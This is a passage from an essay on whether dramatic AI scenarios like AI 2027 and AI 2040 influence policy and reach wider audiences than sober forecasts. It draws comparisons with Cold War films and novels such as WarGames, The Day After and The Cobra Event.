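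Hawley chose the second interpretation, at least in public, even with Kokotajlo sitting in front of him. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that his call for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. His call is more likely to be sincere for that reason, but this doesn't show that AI 2027 prompted it. He and Blumenthal had already proposed a licensing system for advanced AI in September 2023.

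### How to tell whether a scenario mattered

The best evidence that a scenario influenced a bill would come from the bill's drafts. If a draft changed shortly after the sponsor read a scenario, and the new passage dealt with something unusual in that scenario, coincidence would be unlikely. A general requirement that AI be safe could have come from many sources, but a cap on AI research at 10% of a company's computing power would strongly suggest Kokotajlo's influence. Even so, his testimony would be a likelier source than AI 2027, which he wrote a year and a half before he testified.

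Staff emails and briefing notes would also help, particularly if they showed that an official changed their mind after reading a text. Interviews are less reliable, because an official who has just voted for a popular bill may prefer to credit a constituent's letter over an AI scenario, and an author will be tempted to believe any politician who credits the scenario.

Researchers could also run an experiment to test whether a scenario's plot influences legislators beyond its argument, which hearing transcripts can't show. They could brief randomly chosen legislative offices on a scenario, give others a sober report with the same conclusions and give the rest nothing, then compare the questions legislators asked, the bills they sponsored and how they voted. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson did something similar in New Mexico in 2008. They polled voters about a spending proposal and sent randomly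 chosen state legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators became more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. An experiment with AI scenarios would be harder, because legislators talk to one another and many have already heard of AI 2027.

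## Films and novels that reached Cold War and technology policy

Without an experiment of that kind, the best evidence comes from older cases. At least three American presidents watched a film or read a novel about a catastrophe and then discussed it with officials. Archives have released diaries, drafts and memos from two of those episodes. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, describes a "WarGames Effect" in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*. In his account, scientists help tell a frightening story about a preventable future, hoping that someone with power or money will take the danger seriously.

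### "WarGames" and computer security

In *WarGames*, a teenager dials into the computer of America's air defence command, mistakes it for a game and almost starts a nuclear war. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next evening. Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, arranged the screening by phoning Nancy Reagan's office. He had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties.

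On 8 June 1983, at a White House meeting on another subject, Reagan retold the plot of *WarGames* in detail and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. The journalist Fred Kaplan, who uncovered the story, told Knowledge at Wharton that Vessey came back a week later and said, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

Fifteen months after the question, Reagan signed directive NSDD-145, the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, the leading role in securing government computers that held sensitive information. The published text attributes the threat to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and criminals, and does not mention the film or nuclear weapons.

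Kaplan believes that the question led to the directive, and the dates are consistent with this. According to a CIA routing slip attached to an early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a working group first met on 29 August 1983, nearly 12 weeks after Reagan spoke. Its job was to rewrite a 1977 telecommunications directive, and the NSA had supplied the draft. The CIA official who wrote the slip didn't mention the film, but he noted that adding computers, which Reagan had asked about, significantly changed the directive's scope.

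Vessey's staff passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA and wanted the policy. Latham later took charge of drafting the directive.

The 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee, also made national news that summer by breaking into government and company computers. One of them testified to a House subcommittee in September, and the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) credits reports about the group with drawing attention to the problem. It also cites a 241-page study of computer security that researchers at the Library of Congress had finished in February 1983, four months before the film opened. The subcommittee recommended a national policy and a central body to oversee it. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985)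 later found NSDD-145 broadly in line with those recommendations. Some such policy would probably have come within a few years even without the film.

The computer scientist Willis Ware played a part in nearly all of these events. He warned in 1967 that nobody could keep secrets on a computer network with many users, but the team building the forerunner of the internet asked not to have security requirements imposed on it. He later advised the writers of *WarGames*, who wanted to know whether their plot was plausible, and told them that officers sometimes left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. In October 1983 he testified to the House subcommittee. Sixteen years of expert advice had failed to bring his warning to a president, but the film did so within a day of its release.

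Reagan's question didn't determine what the directive would contain. The White House's September 1983 draft and a fuller, undated one, also titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, covered information whose loss could harm the national interest or the rights of Americans. The final version covered only information whose loss could harm national security. Officials also replaced a promise to work with private companies with a weaker one to encourage and advise them. Congress then passed a law that kept the NSA from setting standards for civilian computers.

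By October 1986 officials were issuing further rules under the directive, including the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). MEL Magazine nevertheless claims that privacy concerns stopped the directive's committee from ever forming. Kaplan says high-level interest lapsed until about 1997, when an NSA team used commercially available equipment to break into the Pentagon's networks.

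Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees also watched clips from the film before Congress passed the first federal anti-hacking law in 1984. But *Attacks on computers* counts six House bills on computer crime in the 1983 session alone, and Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced one in 1977. Like the scene from *The Matrix* at the 2025 hearing, the clips seem to have illustrated a bill that somebody was already writing.

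### "The Day After" and arms control

ABC's film *The Day After* shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and the slow deaths of the survivors. Reagan watched a tape of it on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the broadcast. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) called it "very effective" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war, which was already his policy.

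On 18 November 1983, Reagan wrote that *The Day After* was "'anti-nuke' propaganda" and that his administration would "take over" the film and use it to argue for continuing its existing policy. ABC broadcast the film two days later, with Secretary of State George Shultz due to appear straight afterwards. About 100 million people, more than two in five Americans, watched it.

The case that *The Day After* had a large effect rests on Reagan's later policy toward the Soviet Union. In January 1984 he gave an unusually conciliatory speech about the country, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan's policy had changed before Gorbachev took power, and that the film was one of several shocks in the autumn of 1983 that changed it.

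The film's effect on Reagan is hard to separate from that of the other shocks. In early November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that simulated the use of nuclear weapons and that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for a real attack. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled in 2009 that the Soviet reaction was on the president's mind that month, according to the National Security Archive. Reagan dismissed the film as propaganda in his diary on 18 November, and wrote in the same entry that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that somebody ought to reassure them. That day he also attended a briefing on America's plans for nuclear war, which he found "most sobering".

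Some of the change in Reagan's approach had begun before he saw the film. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* reports that he took an intensive course in nuclear command in November 1981 and took part in a war exercise the following year. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* recounts that he replied "Great" when Shultz suggested in February 1983 that he meet the Soviet ambassador. A historian writing in War on the Rocks became convinced, after 20 years of studying the records, that Reagan sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. If so, Reagan already held the view that the film supposedly gave him, although the film did upset him.

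Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who attended most of the Camp David screenings, denies that films shaped Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. Weinberg was loyal to Reagan and may not like the idea that Hollywood influenced him. But he is one of the few people who saw Reagan watch them, and even close advisers found Reagan hard to read. According to *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), the head of the CIA confided to Colin Powell, then national security adviser, that he couldn't tell whether the president agreed with him. Powell, who saw Reagan a dozen times a day, said he was "in the same boat".

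The best-known evidence for the film's influence is probably false. According to a popular story, Reagan sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram after the 1987 treaty saying the film had played a part in it. Meyer later said that no such telegram existed.

The film could also have influenced policy through public opinion. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, gives the peace movement much of the credit for the treaties. He notes that many Americans credit Reagan's military build-up instead, but that former Soviet leaders deny it intimidated them. The movement, however, was at its height before the film was broadcast. The House had passed a nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983, and most Americans told pollsters they supported a freeze.

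Surveys found that the film changed few opinions:

- William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University telephoned several hundred adults across the country just before the broadcast and several hundred more just after it. Views on defence and arms control were nearly the same in both groups.
- Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after, which makes small changes easier to detect. They found that the film mainly made nuclear war more prominent in people's minds and had weaker effects on their views about policy.

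Polls of this kind can miss modest effects, because with 500 people in each group, a shift of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance. But they would have detected a transformation in public opinion, and Reagan won 49 of the 50 states a year after the broadcast.

### "The Cobra Event" and biological attack

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) is about a man who releases an engineered virus in New York. The virus makes its victims mutilate themselves. President Bill Clinton read the book, and the New York Times reported in 1998 that it had alarmed him enough that he asked intelligence experts whether such an attack was credible.

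In April 1998 Clinton met a group of scientists to discuss the threat. In May he announced a plan to stockpile medicines and vaccines, and in June he asked Congress for $294 million, partly for the stockpile. The following January he requested nearly $1.4 billion for protection against chemical and biological terrorism, more than double what the government had spent two years earlier. His speeches and budgets document these requests, but the link to the novel comes from accounts by reporters and former officials.

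Clinton had other reasons to worry. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, and UN inspectors learned that Iraq had filled weapons with anthrax. Congress passed a law in 1996 to train American cities to respond to such attacks. In December 1997 the Pentagon announced that it would vaccinate all its troops against anthrax. Spending would therefore have risen without Preston's novel. Clinton's personal interest probably made it rise faster, because officials give more priority to a subject the president keeps asking about, but nobody can say how much of the spending was due to the novel.

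Like *WarGames*, the novel raised a question that experts could answer. They could tell Clinton which parts of the plot were feasible and what the country lacked, such as vaccines, and he could then ask Congress to pay for them.

### The nuclear winter campaign

In the fourth case, scientists publicised a finding as if it were a film. On 30 October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan described "nuclear winter" in Parade, a Sunday newspaper magazine with a circulation of more than 20 million. He warned that smoke from burning cities could block the sun and freeze much of the Northern Hemisphere. A conference in Washington followed the next day. The paper he wrote with four colleagues appeared in Science on 23 December, nearly eight weeks after the Parade article, although about 100 scientists had reviewed the work at a closed meeting that spring.

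The paper estimated that a large nuclear war could lower temperatures on land to between −15 and −25°C. Its model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no oceans to supply warmth and no seasons. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found a temperature drop less than half as large. They wrote that the original apocalyptic conclusions now had a vanishingly low probability. Sagan's team also published milder estimates in 1990. In 2007, however, Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found that a full-scale war could cool the whole planet by 7 or 8°C and that the cold would last for years.

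Sagan's critics could accuse him of promoting a preliminary result to the public, and his defenders could reply that the danger was real. Both had a point. The early publicity led officials to examine the question years sooner, but it also made a normal scientific correction look like a retreat.

The nuclear winter finding reached the leaders of both the United States and the Soviet Union. Congress ordered the Pentagon to report on it, and Reagan mentioned the risk of a ruined climate in a 1985 interview. But in its report, published in March 1985, the Pentagon used nuclear winter as another argument for deterrence and for Reagan's planned missile shield. The administration had used *The Day After* in the same way. Gorbachev recalled in 2000 that the research had been a great stimulus to act, but he was speaking more than a decade later, and he had also had strong economic reasons to cut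 military spending. The world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until 1986, three years after Sagan's article, and peaked at about 70,000 warheads.

### Large audiences and little effect

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film in which swarms of palm-sized drones use face recognition to hunt down politicians and students. They showed it to diplomats at a United Nations meeting in Geneva on autonomous weapons, and millions of people watched it online. The film had a simple story, a respected scientist and an audience of officials already discussing the subject, all of which many campaigners want.

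Eight years later there was still no treaty. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any military power developing such weapons could block one. None of those powers' leaders is known to have changed position because of the film. In 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to address the problem, but its resolutions aren't binding. The film may have helped campaigners recruit supporters. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on its autonomous weapons policy, objected at the time that the plot assumed nobody would build defences.

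The BBC's *Threads* (1984), about a nuclear attack on Sheffield, had nearly seven million viewers and is arguably more harrowing than *The Day After*. Margaret Thatcher's government still went ahead with new nuclear submarines. Scientists helped to make *Contagion* (2011) partly as a warning, but it didn't prepare governments for Covid. In 2021, however, Britain's health secretary, Matt Hancock, said he had learned from the film to expect a scramble for vaccines, though it wasn't his main source of advice.

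Asteroid films show how easily people credit a film with starting a concern that it only illustrated. In 1990, Congress asked NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids, eight years before *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out. Yet Kirby told MEL Magazine that the two films made asteroid strikes a respectable topic and even brought about public hearings.

The most recent presidential example is Joe Biden, who watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) at Camp David the summer it came out. In the film, a rogue AI sinks a submarine and corrupts intelligence systems around the world. Biden signed a long executive order on AI that October. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with him, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

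The only evidence that the film influenced the order is Reed's remark, which was close to a joke. He didn't claim that the film had changed any of the order's text. Biden had met AI company heads in May and outside experts in June, before the film's release in July, and the White House was already working on the order that month. Reed also mentioned that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and heard about voice cloning, which are much closer than the film to what the order covers.

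### What the strong cases have in common

| Work | Powerful viewer or reader | Question for staff | Already under way | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* | Reagan | Can outsiders break into military computers? | Old directive, and an NSA that wanted a bigger role | Faster or broader directive |
| *The Cobra Event* | Clinton | Is such an attack possible? | Programmes against biological terrorism | Faster growth in spending |
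| *The Day After* | Reagan | None known | Arms talks and Shultz's diplomacy | Disputed |
| Nuclear winter | Reagan and Gorbachev | How cold would it get? | Arms talks | More research, otherwise unclear |
| *Slaughterbots* | None known | None known | Talks that any country could block | Little |
| *Mission: Impossible* | Biden | None known | Executive order on AI | Little or none |

Audience size seems to matter least. Reagan asked about *WarGames* five days after it opened, before it could have influenced public opinion, while *The Day After* had no clear effect even though 100 million people watched it.

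A question with a factual answer helps because somebody can be assigned to answer it. Vessey could find out whether outsiders could break into military computers, and the answer implied that somebody should fix them. How to prevent nuclear war is a much more important question, but a general can't answer it in a week. A factual answer isn't always enough, though. Scientists studied how cold a nuclear winter would be, but their answer didn't tell officials what to do, and supporters and opponents of the missile shield could both use it.

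When officials are already preparing a policy, a quick result after a film is more likely, but the claim that the film caused it is weaker. If a directive would have taken three years and a president's question, prompted by the film, brought it out in 15 months, then the film sped it up by 21 months and perhaps shaped some of the wording. Nobody knows the true figure, and it could be zero.

These conditions come from only six cases, which people remember because something happened afterwards. The Reagans watched films at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights for eight years, several hundred in all. Suppose 30 of those films dealt with a public problem, and the government issued a new policy on the problem within 15 months in 20% of cases. Six films would then seem to have changed policy even if none of them had any effect. A journalist could write an oral history of each of those six,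 quoting eyewitnesses who remember that the president seemed affected, and nobody would write about the other 24.

The stories also become neater as people retell them. Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton that the directive came 10 months after Reagan's question, although his own book gives 15. A hacker who had advised the *WarGames* writers told MEL Magazine that the film led both superpowers to take weapons systems offline and put more humans in charge, which "made the world safer". He offered no evidence for this, and the published directive doesn't deal with nuclear weapons.

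## Comparing the audiences of dramatic scenarios and sober forecasts

Reagan's question about *WarGames* shows that one viewer can matter more than millions of others. But people also claim that dramatic AI scenarios reach far more readers than sober forecasts do, and testing that claim requires audience figures.

A fair comparison uses the same measure for every work over the same period after release, and accounts for differences in promotion, length and format. The choice of period alone can reverse the result. Suppose a story gets 900,000 visits in its first month and 100,000 in total over the next eleven, while a forecasting site gets 100,000 every month. After one month the story has nine times as many visits as the site, but after a year it has 1 million and the site has 1.2 million.

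View counts for different formats aren't directly comparable, since people can take in a chart in ten seconds but need more than an hour to read AI 2027. Promotion also affects readership. A story that the New York Times covers in its launch week is much more likely to find readers than an essay that a research institute posts on its website, so a larger audience for the story is weak evidence that people prefer stories.

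### Eight works and many gaps

The closest sober counterpart to AI 2027 is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to reorganise around a new technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay on 14 April 2025, 11 days after AI 2027 came out.

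The International AI Safety Report 2026 reviews the research on AI's capabilities and risks. More than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote it for governments. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, regularly asks a panel of several hundred experts how likely various AI developments are. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to contribute.

| Work | Released | Audience figure | Who else carried it |
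|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Almost 1 million site visitors in the first weeks | 80,000 Hours video, with 8.9 million views by December 2025 |
| AI 2040 | July 2026 | 200 likes on the launch post in four months | *The Diary of a CEO* podcast |
| "AI as Normal Technology" | April 2025 | – | The New Yorker |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | February 2026 | – | A summit of governments in New Delhi |
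| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Regular surveys | – | – |
| Metaculus | Continuously updated | – | – |
| METR's chart of task lengths | March 2025 | METR's whole site ranked about 247,000th in October 2025 | Shumer's essay, with about 80 million displays on X |
| The claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail | Summer 2025 | – | Fortune and the financial press |

A dash means that the figure is missing, which doesn't imply a small audience. Organisations are more likely to announce visitor numbers when they are impressive. Kokotajlo and colleagues published theirs in a cheerful post that also mentioned the memes people had made about them. An institute whose report drew 4,000 visitors would have little reason to announce it, so the published figures are probably higher than those for a typical scenario.

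Metaculus shows how many people have made a prediction on each question, and well over a thousand have done so on its best-known questions about general AI. Those people produced the forecasts, so their number doesn't measure the forecasts' audience.

The only directly comparable figures come from Similarweb, which ranked the AI 2027 site about 65,000th in the world in October 2025, well ahead of METR's. The two works came out within a few weeks of each other, so both had been available for about the same time. However, people can copy METR's chart into a post or a slide without sending anyone to its site, while AI 2027 is a 71-page story that is hard to read anywhere except on its own site. The ranks therefore understate the chart's reach more than the story's.

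Some readers also found the sober essay, "AI as Normal Technology", through the dramatic scenario, AI 2027. Joshua Rothman discussed the two together in the New Yorker in May 2025. On a personal web page, *Future of the AI and Humanity*, amirpasha also used them as guides to "two very different worlds". Journalists who write about a frightening scenario often want a credible opposing view, so AI 2027 may have brought Narayanan and Kapoor some of their readers.

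### Substitutes for audience figures

Researchers who lack audience figures can use other measures, provided they apply each one to every work. The four obvious choices all have biases:

- Google Trends shows how often people search for a phrase compared with other phrases. This works well for "Metaculus", which has no other meaning. But "metr" is the Polish and Czech word for metre, so METR would look very famous in Warsaw.
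- News archives count articles, including reprints. A search for "AI 2027" would find the many stories about a postponed apocalypse that copied the Guardian in January 2026, and count each as a separate mention.
- Scholarly citations favour works that academics can easily cite, such as METR's paper. They also take years to build up, which puts anything from 2026 at a disadvantage.
- Mentions in official records favour the International AI Safety Report, because governments asked for it.

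A work that led in searches, news coverage, citations and official records would probably have the largest audience. If dramatic scenarios led in searches and news but trailed sober forecasts in citations and official records, it would be more accurate to say that the two reach different people.

### A second scenario from the same team

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because largely the same people wrote a scenario that ends well. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence. AI companies publish all their research, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026).

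Most of the plan is about verification, or how each country could check that the other is keeping its word. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, the two governments take joint control of new AI chips, trace about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that the other side can inspect. The plan assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5% and trains a dangerous military AI on them. It calculates that this would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage, which is one reason it doesn't call for a slowdown much longer than that.

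The middle of AI 2040 is close to utopian. AI systems as capable as the best humans take over most office work, diseases disappear, and by 2035 Americans each receive a dividend worth $1.6 million per year, adjusted for falling prices. AI 2040 is therefore as much a dramatic scenario as AI 2027. Comparing their audiences can show whether a catastrophic scenario attracts more readers than a hopeful one, but not whether dramatic scenarios attract more readers than sober forecasts.

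The available measures look like this:

| Measure | AI 2027 | AI 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Site visitors in the first weeks | Almost 1 million | – |
| Hacker News points and comments | 949 and 621 | – |
| Likes on the launch post | – | 200 |
| Press given early access | New York Times | Axios |
| Long interviews in the first weeks | Dwarkesh Patel, *Hard Fork* and others | *The Diary of a CEO* and the 80,000 Hours podcast |
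| Senior official known to have read it | Vance, within seven weeks | – |

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, drew a very lively discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, on its first day in April 2025. Users there also argued at length about AI 2040, but most figures for that scenario's audience are missing. Within weeks of launching AI 2027, the team posted a round-up of reactions that included visitor figures. It doesn't seem to have posted a similar one in the four months after AI 2040 came out.

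The 200 likes on the launch post probably come mainly from the blog's regular followers, so they are weak evidence about the public. Kokotajlo's transcript of his five-minute speech to the Senate got 146 likes on the same blog, but a scenario that took the team most of a year should have had many times more readers than a transcript.

The rows on promotion are fuller and show that the media readily covered AI 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) announced an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, recorded over two days in late July. The Washington Post covered the plan, and tportal relayed that coverage to Croatian readers. Six days after the launch, Pethokoukis (2026) called the plan "buzzy" in *Superintelligence soon*, though he thought one of the plan's key premises was absurd.

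Kokotajlo also went on *The Diary of a CEO*, whose audience is broader than Patel's. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), he said he had asked about 100 people, some 40 of them from leading AI companies, what would happen when a company automated its AI research. They typically expected it to have a three-month lead over its rivals and to give up only one of those months for safety. Listeners who never read AI 2040 could still learn its main reason for not trusting companies to slow down on their own.

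### The happy ending got lost

Headlines about the plan mostly kept the apocalyptic framing, so people who saw only the headlines got a tone much like that of AI 2027. Axios called the plan a "new warning", and Semafor's *View* presented it as a plan for "AI apocalypse avoidance". Qubit asked in its headline (translated here) whether to expect Canaan, the end of the world or total dictatorship.

Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expected this. He wrote that most people who discuss the plan won't read it, and listed the five points most likely to survive, in order:

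1. We should slow down AI development.
2. To do that, we should make a deal with China.
3. We should monitor the world's main sources of computing power.
4. Each side should be able to destroy the other's data centres if it cheats.
5. Things will still happen extremely fast.

Axios's summary, "slow everything down", covers only the first. The fifth, which contains most of the good news, is the easiest to drop. Semafor's reporter asked Kokotajlo whether a message about prosperity would win more support than fear had. Kokotajlo replied that his team had aimed for careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into something inspiring.

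Some critics also found AI 2040's happy ending politically unrealistic. Semafor's reporter compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. A software developer whom Mowshowitz quoted found the technology roughly plausible but the politics naive, and doubted that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in Canada. AI 2040 needs governments to make one good decision after another, which is harder to believe than the mistakes that lead to disaster in AI 2027. Scott Alexander admitted that the good decisions were a deliberate device, and that the story applies it only to America while other countries behave naturally.

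### Too many differences

Even complete visitor figures for both scenarios wouldn't reveal the effect of the happier ending, because a lot else changed:

- Kokotajlo and colleagues described AI 2027 as "not a recommendation or exhortation", but AI 2040 is mainly a recommendation. Readers can check a prediction month by month, and journalists can write about it each time the authors revise it. A recommendation doesn't come true or fail on a particular date.
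- AI 2040 was a sequel. The authors were already famous, which helped them get interviews, but their basic story was no longer new.
- Alexander wrote less of AI 2040 and isn't listed as an author. Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead joined the four remaining authors.
- The release date moved twice. Alexander explained that the team first postponed it and then brought it forward, which may have disrupted the publicity.
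- The news was different. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems a week after AI 2040 came out, so the plan soon had to compete with a real emergency.

The last difference could have helped as well as hurt. Mowshowitz reported in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that in September, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. If visits to the AI 2040 site rose that week, the news would explain most of the increase.

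Richard Ngo, who helped the team improve AI 2040, thought readers couldn't tell which parts the authors wanted to happen and which they had included for realism, a problem that could affect either ending. He also advised the team to remove all the dates so people wouldn't fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz disagreed, saying critics would then have mocked the plan for having no dates.

The AI Futures Project could run a much better test with AI 2027, whose readers reach a fork and choose either the race ending or the slowdown ending. The two endings share the same authors, launch and preceding text. The site's records might show which ending more people opened first and how many finished each. If the site also randomly swapped the positions of the two buttons, the result would be fairly strong evidence about whether readers prefer catastrophe, but only for people who had already read most of a long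 scenario.

### Sober work that travelled

METR's chart came from a technical paper and had no story, but it still reached a large audience. METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then tested which ones AI systems could complete. In March 2025 it reported that the length of task the best systems could complete had been doubling about every seven months for six years. Each step up the chart's vertical axis multiplies the length of the task, so the trend appears as a nearly straight line that anyone can extend with a ruler to get a prediction.

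METR's chart has been especially influential among forecasters. AI Futures Project wrote that the trend has flaws but is still the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Shumer also relied on the trend in his dramatic essay, which reached a huge audience on X. An editor at Fortune cut that passage, judging that general readers could do without it.

People also drop the line's conditions when they repeat it. The best-known version shows the length of tasks that AI completes half the time. At the launch, the top system managed tasks that take a person about an hour by that standard, but only tasks that take about 15 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time. Someone who hears that "AI can now do an hour of work" would probably expect it to succeed more than half the time.

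METR's other famous result made AI look less impressive. In July 2025 it reported an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and not for others. They took 19% longer with the tools but thought they had been 20% faster. People repeated both of METR's results widely, which suggests that a surprising result can spread whether it makes AI look better or worse.

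The claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by a group linked to MIT. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders and reviewed about 300 announced projects. Fortune reported the figure in August. Technology shares fell that week, and journalists partly blamed the report, although Sam Altman had also just said investors were overexcited about AI. It is as hard to attribute that fall to the report as it is to attribute the February 2026 fall to Citrini.

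The figure is less clear than it looks. For AI tools designed for a particular task, the researchers reported these shares of organisations:

| Stage | Share of all organisations |
|---|---|
| Looked into such a tool | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% |
| Put it into regular use | 5% |

95% of organisations hadn't put such a tool into regular use, including 80% that had never tried one. Among those that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded (5 ÷ 20). The headline figure also leaves out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which about 40% of organisations had adopted. Journalists share the blame for the simplification with the researchers, whose own summary described just 5% of pilots as successful. AI 2027 likewise contributed to its own simplification by having the year in its title.

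### One number, one picture, one surprise

These sober works share some features with the dramatic ones. AI 2027 has a year, METR has a line on a graph, and the MIT-linked report has a percentage, all of which people can repeat without having read the original. Each work also contradicted what many people believed at the time and gave people something to cite in arguments they were already having. A manager who disliked her company's AI project, for example, could quote the report's 95% figure without knowing how the researchers had arrived at it.

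A single number isn't enough to attract press coverage, however. Metaculus publishes one for each question, with a chart, but it rarely changes much from one day to the next. When a forecast drifts by a month or two, journalists have no obvious day to write about it. AI 2027, METR's paper and *The GenAI Divide* each had a release date, so journalists could report them as news.

"AI as Normal Technology" has a release date and a memorable title, but it can't be summed up in a number. Its main claim is also harder to picture, because a slow change spread over thousands of workplaces has no single scene to describe. The International AI Safety Report has hundreds of pages and many findings, some of which its authors disagree about, so two journalists covering it may report completely different things.

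This pattern is only a guess, since it comes from works that people remember because they spread. Consultancies and institutes publish surprising percentages about AI every week, and most are soon forgotten. To test the guess, researchers would need to list every AI report published in a given month, ask people who don't know how widely each report spread to score it for numbers, pictures and surprise, and count its mentions a year later. If reports with one striking number were mentioned no more than the rest, something else, such as the MIT name, must have made the 95% figure spread.

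### Writing for a few readers

Some sober work isn't meant for a mass audience. Governments wanted the International AI Safety Report so that their officials could start from a common account of the evidence. For that purpose, it matters what share of those officials use it.

Suppose that 1,000 officials around the world work on AI rules. A sober report written for them has 20,000 readers, including 600 of the officials, while a scenario has a million readers, including 100 of them. The scenario has 50 times as many readers but reaches only a sixth as many officials, a difference that total readership doesn't show. Adding a plot to the report would be a mistake if it attracted another 200,000 readers but lost 300 of the officials.

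AI 2040 tries to serve both audiences. The main text is a story, but more than a dozen supplements cover subjects such as how to find hidden data centres. According to Alexander, the team left the question of how to auction off galaxies out of the main text because it might put off policymakers in Washington. One reader in *ai 2040 plan a thread*, an online discussion, nevertheless thought the piece was too strange to persuade politicians and struggled to understand whom such scenarios are for.

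Kokotajlo answers that the plan is meant for a crisis. He expects an American president to panic about AI at some point. According to tportal, he told the Washington Post that he hopes ideas such as Plan A will already be part of the public debate by then. In that case, the most important readers may be a few officials who open the supplement on verification several years after the launch, and visitor figures from July 2026 can't show whether they will.

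## Whether circulation gives readers a distorted picture

If dramatic scenarios reach far more people than sober forecasts, readers could get a misleading picture of the future even if every text they read is careful and honest. Two filters affect what they see. The *authorship filter* is which futures writers choose to write about. Few people would spend months on a story in which little happens. The *circulation filter* is everything that determines which published texts reach a reader, including editors, podcast hosts, friends and ranked feeds.

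An invented example shows how much circulation can skew what people read. Suppose authors publish 100 scenarios, 20 of them dramatic, and each dramatic one gets 30 times as many readers as each of the others. If we count one calm scenario's readership as one unit, the dramatic scenarios account for 600 of 680 units, so they make up 20% of what authors publish but 88% of what people read. Someone who comes across five of these scenarios has a 53% chance of seeing only dramatic ones.

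Authors also filter scenarios before they circulate, by choosing which ones to write. Suppose they could choose from 1,000 equally plausible futures, 50 of them dramatic, and wrote scenarios for 20 of the dramatic ones and 80 of the other 950. Dramatic futures would make up 5% of the possibilities but 20% of the written scenarios, so a reader who corrected perfectly for circulation would still arrive at 20%.

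Reading only calm forecasts can mislead people too. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock looked back at The Economist's predictions for 2011, which had given no hint of the Arab uprisings, the Japanese earthquake or the killing of Osama bin Laden. So although the 88% in the example is wrong as a picture of what authors have published, it could be a better guide to what will happen than the 20%.

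To show that circulation gives readers a distorted view of the future, a critic needs four premises:

1. Dramatic work circulates more than sober work.
2. Wide circulation is not a sign of accuracy.
3. Readers don't correct for what they aren't shown.
4. Their beliefs or priorities shift as a result.

### Does drama get more coverage?

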